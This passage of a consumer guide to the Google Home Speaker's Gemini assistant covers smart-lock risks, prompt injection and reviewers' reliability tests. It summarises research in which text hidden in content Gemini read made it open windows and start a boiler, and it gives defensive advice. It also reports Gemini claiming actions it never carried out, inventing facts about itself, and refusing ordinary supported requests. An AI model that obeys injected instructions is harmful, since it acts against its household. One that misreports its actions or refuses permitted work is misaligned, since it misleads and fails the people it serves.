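The instructions don't make clear whether the speaker can unlock a door. Yale's *Integrating with Google Home* says owners can ask Google to unlock the door and then say a PIN. Nuki, another lock maker, warns that voice commands to lock and unlock doors no longer work because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation involving the PIN, but the same Nuki page still lists both commands as examples. In August 2025, a Google employee wrote on the company's support forum that Gemini blocked requests to unlock doors or open garages, but the question was about a Pixel Watch.

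The owner should therefore test the lock while standing next to it with a key. Someone not enrolled in Voice Match should ask the speaker to unlock the door, first without giving the PIN and then with a wrong one. If the door unlocks either time, the owner should disconnect the lock. A spoken PIN is weak protection if visitors can hear it, so it shouldn't match the code for the alarm or a bank card.

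For other appliances, it helps to consider the worst result of a mistaken command. An oven or space heater that turns on in an empty house is dangerous. Unlinking the manufacturer's service may disconnect all its products, including harmless ones such as lamps. If a Matter device has no linked account, the owner can remove the device itself from Google Home.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text the assistant will read, so that it follows them as if they came from the user. This is hard to prevent because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it looks up as text, and has no completely reliable way to distinguish commands from information.

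*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) showed that text Gemini read on a user's behalf could make it operate home devices. The researchers used this method to open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment. They tested the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and a Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They did not test the Google Home Speaker, which went on sale ten months later.

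Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical risks. These ratings combine the possible damage with how easy the attack would be, so they don't measure how often attacks would succeed or how many people had suffered one. The researchers estimated that defenses could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

The researchers had told Google about the problem in February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. In a statement included in the paper, Google said it had made the fixes a high priority and put several in place before publication. The assistant would ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, handle web links more strictly and use software that looks for malicious instructions. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on its products and recorded them on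 video.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, repeatedly tests Gemini models with attacks that adapt to the defenses, then uses the results to make the models more resistant. This is better than testing against a fixed list of attacks, because real attackers also change their methods. But a more resistant model can still be fooled, so the confirmations matter too. If the speaker unexpectedly asks whether to open or unlock something, the user should say no.

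The speaker's assistant can read information from other people and control devices, the two abilities that make such an attack possible. That doesn't prove that the 2025 attacks, or new ones, would work on it. A household can lower the risk by keeping locks and heaters disconnected and by not giving the assistant access to email and calendars that the household rarely asks about.

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a stricter assistant isn't always better. It covers a related problem, in which an assistant mistakes speech from a television, text on a screen or a conversation between people for a command. The researchers filmed acted scenes in a home and scored 17 clips. The right response was to do nothing in 14 of them and to act in the other three.

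Simple detectors, which respond to signs such as a wake word or a body position, would have acted in all 17 cases, although only three required action. No AI model working alone carried out any of those three actions, which included raising an alert when a person really fell. A setup in which several models checked one another's decisions got one of the three right. Giving a model a transcript of the sound made it less safe, and it acted in four of the 14 scenes where it should have done nothing.

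An assistant that refused every request would have scored 82% on this test, so even a useless assistant can score highly. Zhang and colleagues calculated that choosing the better of the two approaches for each scene would raise the score to 94%, but they didn't build a system that could make that choice. With so few scenes, one different decision changes the score by about six percentage points. The models were versions of Qwen, not Gemini, and most of them also analyzed video, which the Google Home Speaker can't record. The results don't show how often the speaker will act on speech from the television, but they suggest that reducing false commands without losing real ones is still unsolved.

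### What a household can't control

A household can choose how long its requests stay in Home History, who can search the cameras and which devices the assistant can operate. These choices limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, but they don't make the speaker better at recognizing "Hey Google" or Gemini better at rejecting malicious instructions. Owners also have to trust Google to delete data when it says it will and to remove identifying details before reviewers see a transcript.

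Owners also depend on Google for security fixes. Google promises automatic security updates until at least June 2031, five years after it first sold the speaker in its US store. The period doesn't restart with each purchase, so someone who buys the speaker in the summer of 2029 can count on only about two years of updates.

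## Testing whether the assistant is reliable enough

Reviewers who used the Google Home Speaker in the summer of 2026 mostly agreed that Gemini understands ordinary speech well, but disagreed about how reliably and quickly it then does what people ask. Slow responses, wrong actions, mistaken refusals, lost context and false answers have different causes, so a household needs to know which problem it has in order to fix it.

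### Slow responses

Android Central's reviewer spent a week with the speaker in a house that already had several Google speakers. Questions about cameras, lights and weather took about a second. But setting a timer often took 20 to 25 seconds, and adding bananas to a grocery list took 5 to 10. Restarting the speaker made no difference.

The pattern is odd because setting a timer is one of the easiest jobs an assistant has. The same reviewer asked the assistant every night to turn off all the lights except the bedroom light, which is a harder request to interpret, and had no complaint about the result. The delay therefore probably had little to do with how hard the request was. The reviewer thought it was almost certainly a bug and wrote that Google knew about it.

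The Verge's reviewer also had trouble with lights. Tuohy (2026) tested the speaker for five days for *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn’t ready for it*, and "Turn on the lights" sometimes took close to 10 seconds. She also asked Gemini, in a single request, to turn off the lights in one room, adjust the thermostat and turn on the lights in another room. It did all three correctly but took 10 seconds, while Amazon's Alexa+ completed the same request in under three seconds.

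Tuohy expected the new speaker to respond faster than the Nest Audio, but it didn't. Pero (2026), in Gizmodo's *Google Home Speaker Review*, found it responded much faster than a Nest Mini he had used since 2019. Doud (2026), in BGR's *Google Home Speaker Review*, called it "Solid, Dependable, And Slow" after a couple of weeks' use. T3's *Google Home Speaker review*, based on a few weeks' use, reported mostly smooth responses with some serious delays.

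In these accounts, the assistant's speed varies a lot. That can be more annoying than a steady delay of two or three seconds, because someone standing in a dark hallway can't tell whether to wait or ask again.

### Wrong actions and mistaken refusals

WIRED's *Google Home Speaker Review* describes using the speaker in a three-story townhouse with two smart thermostats. When the reviewer asked for the air conditioning, a person would probably have asked which unit she meant, but Gemini turned on the upstairs one without asking. It also chose the energy-saving Eco mode, so she had to ask for 75 degrees. When she named both areas in one request, Gemini set both thermostats correctly.

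Gemini got some of Tuohy's clear requests wrong. When she asked for the song "La Noche de Anoche", it announced the right title but played a different song. When she corrected it, it played another wrong song. It also mistook a thermostat command for a question about home security and told her to upgrade to Google Home Premium Advanced.

The television caused the most trouble. Gemini occasionally said it was turning on the living room TV and launching ESPN, then did nothing. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the spoken reply suggests the command worked. Someone in the bedroom who asks Gemini to turn off the oven fan would have no reason to check.

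Most of the timers and reminders set by T3's reviewer worked, but a 20-minute cooking timer ran late, which can ruin a meal. The reviewer had looked at the clock before setting it. Twenty minutes later there was no alert, and the speaker reported 12 minutes remaining. A reminder set in the app also failed to sound on the speaker.

Gemini also refused requests it should have been able to handle. While Tuohy was cooking, she asked when to add the tomatoes, and Gemini wouldn't answer until it had verified her voice. It did the same fairly regularly with her shopping list, even though she had set up Voice Match. At other times, it said TV programs weren't available when they were.

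The refusals in the WIRED review are harder to classify. The reviewer repeatedly asked about things her security cameras could see, such as whether the car was in the garage. Gemini replied either that it couldn't access the information or that she needed a higher subscription tier. Camera questions require the Advanced plan, so at least some of these replies may have been correct. A household should check its plan before counting a refusal as a fault.

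### Lost context and false answers

Gemini was guiding Tuohy through a recipe for cherry tomato pasta sauce when she paused too long, and it lost track of the recipe completely. She wrote that it had "the memory of a goldfish". Gemini Live kept the conversation going, but it couldn't yet control anything in the home. Google began to change that in late November.

False answers were most obvious when Tuohy asked about the assistant itself. Gemini said several times that it had no other voices, although it has a list of them. On a Nest Hub Max, the same question produced invented names, including "Dimitrix" and "Impetus". Aly called Gemini a big upgrade over Google Assistant but also listed hallucinations (confident false statements) among the speaker's faults.

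Gemini did much better on public facts. Engadget's reviewer asked it questions about World Cup fixtures, earlier results and the weather during matches, and it followed them all. Tuohy couldn't get it to make a mistake about the tournament either. She asked which of that day's finished matches were worth watching, and it described them without giving away the scores. These are only a few conversations, but they suggest that people should look up the speaker's features on Google's help pages instead of asking the speaker about them.

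### Why the verdicts differ

| Review | Conditions | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Engadget | Under a week; a few speakers, a robot vacuum and a TV | Good for modest needs (8 out of 10 for the speaker) |
| WIRED | Townhouse with two thermostats and cameras | Pretty good at conversational commands, weak on camera questions |
| Gizmodo | Compared with a 2019 Nest Mini | Fast, but not "super smart" |
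| The Verge | Five days; compared with Alexa+ and older Google devices | Impressive at conversation, but slow and unreliable |
| Android Central | One week; several older Google speakers | Very capable, with inconsistent speed |
| T3 | A few weeks; a smart bulb, Spotify, a routine and reminders | Usually helpful, but not the choice for automations |
| BGR | A couple of weeks; a house full of Google speakers | Dependable but slow |

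Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the tests lasted. For example, if a timer or a lamp failed once in every 200 commands, a reviewer who gave 20 commands a day would have about a 39% chance of seeing a failure within five days and an 88% chance within three weeks. A shorter test could easily miss a fault like T3's late timer.

The reviewers' homes also differ. Engadget's reviewer admitted to not having "the smartest home" and couldn't say how the speaker would handle a complex one. An assistant has little to confuse in a home with one vacuum and one TV. WIRED's reviewer had trouble with the air conditioning because she had two thermostats. Models also did worse in the *SMH-Bench* simulations as homes became more complex.

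The reviewers also compared the speaker with different things. Android Central's reviewer was used to speakers that ignored about half of what people told them, so an assistant that understood nearly everything seemed like a great improvement, even with a slow timer. Tuohy had an Echo Dot Max for comparison. Gemini can be better than the old Google Assistant and still be less dependable than Alexa+.

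Tuohy slightly preferred Alexa+ because it was faster, had better smart-home controls and remembered earlier conversations better. But she thought Gemini was better at working out what people meant. When she said she was cooking and didn't want to get too hot, it turned down the air conditioning. She had seen similar errors with Alexa+, and said it had been painfully slow until Amazon improved it.

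Some other reviewers were more positive. WIRED headlined its review "Leading the Pack, Again". Tom's Guide's *Google Home Speaker review* compared the speaker with the HomePod mini and the Echo Dot Max over a few days and called Gemini "the star". But Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* described the conversational AI as "infuriatingly obtuse". Tuohy's timed request is stronger evidence than a general impression, but one request in one home doesn't establish how often either assistant fails.

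Reviewers even disagree about whether Google's assistant can set up routines by voice. Tuohy wrote that Alexa+ can and Google's assistant can't. Engadget's reviewer started setting one up by voice, to run the vacuum and play music every morning, but had to correct some details in the app. Anyone who wants this feature should try it during the return period.

### What Google has fixed

The seven reviews in the table date from the summer, and Google has updated the assistant several times since.

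Google had been working on the assistant's speed and reliability before the launch. Around March 2026, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*, Kattukaran said that timers, alarms, notes and reminders had become more consistent and that spoken commands started custom routines more reliably. On April 28, Google reported that lights and plugs responded "up to 1.5 seconds" faster, at first only in English, French and Spanish. On May 11, it announced faster device commands, alarms and timers, and on May 27, more work on speed. On June 8, it said that lists and reminders lagged less and that Gemini was better at ignoring background speech.

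The 1.5 seconds is a maximum, like the "up to 40%" that Kattukaran claimed at launch, so most commands may have gained much less. Saving the full 1.5 seconds would halve a three-second wait but would only shorten a 10-second wait to 8.5 seconds.

An announced fix also doesn't always end the problem. In April, Google promised "near-instant" execution for basic timer commands, and in May it said that setting them should be noticeably quicker. Android Central's reviewer was still waiting 20 seconds or more in early July. (Google writes its release notes with the help of Gemini and warns that they may need corrections.)

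After the launch, Google worked on other common complaints. *World Cup scores, better assistance hit Gemini in Google Home update* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the July update made Gemini less likely to cut people off. In August, Google improved Spotify, lighting and broadcasts (spoken announcements sent to other speakers in the home).

By late October, Gemini had been "struggling recently" (Diaz, 2026, *Gemini acting funny?*), and Google released a major patch. Two weeks later, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the patch had dealt with confused voice commands, silent alarms and disappearing speaker groups.

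Her article covered the first November update, which addresses several of the reviewers' complaints. When a request matches more than one device, Gemini can now ask which one the user means, as WIRED's reviewer needed it to do with her thermostats. Google also promised fewer unhelpful refusals and faster timers and alarms, and fixed rare cases in which the assistant hadn't actually set a sleep timer, which stops music after a chosen time.

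On November 25, Google said it had finished rolling out "substantial performance improvements" for the most common smart-home commands, according to release notes that Kellen reproduced. It also said it had fixed a bug that made Gemini lose track of which lights "them" meant in "turn them back on", and another that made it reply that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music.

These changes make the summer reviews a poor guide to the assistant's speed in December. Grush found his own Google speakers dramatically better after the late-November updates. The reviews are still useful for choosing what to test, particularly timers, which Google says it made faster in April, May and November.

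### Complaints in summer and praise in November

When the speaker launched, Engadget's reviewer found the Google Home forum on Reddit "absolutely littered with complaints", many about unreliable automations. People were still unhappy after the August update, according to Morgan (2026) in *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*. TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported that users were criticizing Google for leaving "missing and broken features" unfixed.

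Users' opinions had improved a little by November 23. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, described a Reddit user who had put off switching a Nest Mini to Gemini and did so only to stop the notifications. The user expected the switch to go badly but was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. Steele wrote that until then the move to Gemini had met "mostly with grievances", with occasional reports from satisfied users.

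The praise is more believable because it fits the timing of Google's speed improvements. But the people posting in November may not be the ones who complained in August. Someone who switched late never had the worst version of Gemini, and some of the unhappiest users may have already left for Amazon or Apple. Forum posts could therefore become more positive even if the assistant stayed the same.

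Forum posts also can't provide a failure rate, because they don't show how many homes had no problem. A thousand complaints would be alarming if they came from two thousand homes, but much less so from ten million. Posts often leave out the type of speaker, the bulbs and the state of the Wi-Fi.

Polls include satisfied users, but the Android Authority poll in which 48% of voters saw an improvement had only 64 votes. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 60%. These voters weren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater. A vote for "improved" also doesn't show whether the lights now work 90% or 99% of the time.

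### A test to run at home

A household can get a more useful answer by testing the assistant for five days. The buyer should check the store's return deadline before opening the box, and finish the test a few days before that deadline to leave time for fixing problems and trying again.

The test uses 20 commands the household would normally give. They cover the failures reviewers found, and people can replace any that don't suit their home.

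| Type | Commands | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and plugs | Turn on one lamp; turn off one room; set a lamp to 40 percent; turn off every light but one; turn on a plug; turn off some lights and then say "turn them back on" | 6 |
| Timers and alarms | Set a 10-minute timer; ask how long is left; cancel one of two timers; set an alarm | 4 |
| Music | Play a particular song; change the volume; stop the music | 3 |
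| Lists and reminders | Add an item to the shopping list; set a reminder | 2 |
| Heating and TV | Set one thermostat; start a program on the TV | 2 |
| Questions | Ask for tomorrow's weather; ask for a fact the household already knows | 2 |
| Combined request | Turn off one room, set the heating and turn on a light elsewhere | 1 |

The test uses each command once a day for five days, which makes 100 attempts. Each day's attempts are spread over the day, and everyone who will use the speaker takes part, including anyone with a quiet voice or a strong accent. People speak as they normally would, without choosing their words to help the assistant.

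A request passes only if the speaker does the right thing the first time it is asked. The tester should check the lamp or the list itself, because the spoken reply can be wrong. Timers and alarms should run until they sound. T3's reviewer would have recorded a success if the test had ended when Gemini confirmed the timer.

It helps to record the result, the type of failure and the latency, which is the time between the end of the request and the response or action. Latency is easy to measure from a phone video. The median and slowest times for each type of command are worth noting, since an average can mislead. If nine commands take one second and the tenth takes 25, the average is 3.4 seconds, which matches neither time.

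A comparison makes the results easier to judge. People who still have Google Assistant should run the same test before opting in to Gemini, because Google won't let them switch back. Others may be able to borrow an Echo, connect it to the same lights and give each command to both speakers, as Tuohy did with her three-part request. It's best to alternate which speaker goes first and to mute the microphones on the one that isn't being tested.

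### What the numbers mean

The following illustrative figures assume that the speaker gets 20 commands a day, that each command is equally likely to fail, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

| Success rate | Expected failures | Chance of a day without any |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Two a day | 12% |
| 95% | One a day | 36% |
| 99% | One every five days | 82% |

For a household that makes 20 requests a day, raising the success rate from 95% to 99% would cut failures from about 365 a year to 73, a difference most families would notice.

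A short test can't easily distinguish the two. Suppose all 60 commands succeed in the first three days. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 60 straight successes would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%.

If every attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest failure rate the test can't rule out. A perfect score on all 100 attempts rules out failure rates above about 3%. To rule out anything above 1%, the household would need about 300 successes in a row, or 15 days of testing.

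With five failures in 100 attempts, the true rate could reasonably be from about 2% to 11%. If a borrowed Echo failed twice, the difference could easily be luck. If Gemini failed 15 times and the Echo three times, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. Five days is therefore long enough to find a bad assistant or a large difference between two, but too short to choose between two good ones.

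Real failures also tend to repeat. The command for a lamp with a confusing name may fail on all five days while the other 19 commands work perfectly. That is much better than five different commands each failing once, because renaming the lamp might fix the problem permanently. The household should therefore check which commands failed before looking at the total.

Some failures also matter more than others. The test includes only 20 attempts with timers and alarms, so even if they all work, the failure rate could be as high as 14%. A test this short doesn't justify relying on the speaker alone to wake you for a flight, and a phone alarm is a free backup.

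### What to do about a failure

| Failure | First step | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| A light or plug is slow | Try it in the Google Home app | Put predictable actions on a schedule, and report the delay |
| The wrong device responds | Check its room and give it a distinctive name | Use its full name, or make a routine |
| The assistant refuses a task it supports | Relink the service, and check Voice Match and the subscription plan | Report it |
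| It loses track of the conversation | Name the device or subject again | Make a routine for a sequence the household uses often |
| It gives a false answer | Check another source and report the error | Stop using it for that kind of question |
| It confirms an action but does nothing | Try the device in the app, then relink its service | Report it, and don't use voice for anything important on that device |

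When a lamp responds slowly to voice commands, controlling it from the app helps locate the delay. If it is just as slow, the cause is probably the lamp, its manufacturer's service or the Wi-Fi, and a different speaker may not help. If it responds at once, the delay is more likely to be in the assistant.

It helps to give devices distinct names early. Even people can easily confuse a "bedroom lamp" with a "bedroom light", so "reading lamp" and "ceiling light" are better names. It also helps if no lamp has the same name as a room.

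A routine is useful for requests that people make the same way every day, such as turning off the downstairs lights and lowering the heating at bedtime. Gemini then has less to interpret, though it still has to recognize the phrase that starts the routine. A scheduled routine doesn't need a spoken command, so it suits a porch light better.

A problem report should include the exact words and the time. In April, Google added more detailed diagnostic information to reports sent through the app, and in May it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to smart displays. A report may help Google find the fault, but the buyer shouldn't let the return deadline pass while waiting for a repair.

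After each change, it helps to repeat the failed command at least 10 times over a couple of days. If something the household needs daily still fails, or the delays are longer than people will tolerate, it makes sense to return the speaker. Exchanging it for another Google speaker will rarely help, because Tuohy found Gemini much the same on the Nest Audio and both displays she tried. An exchange is more likely to help if the speaker often mishears people when other speakers in the same room don't, since it may have a faulty microphone.
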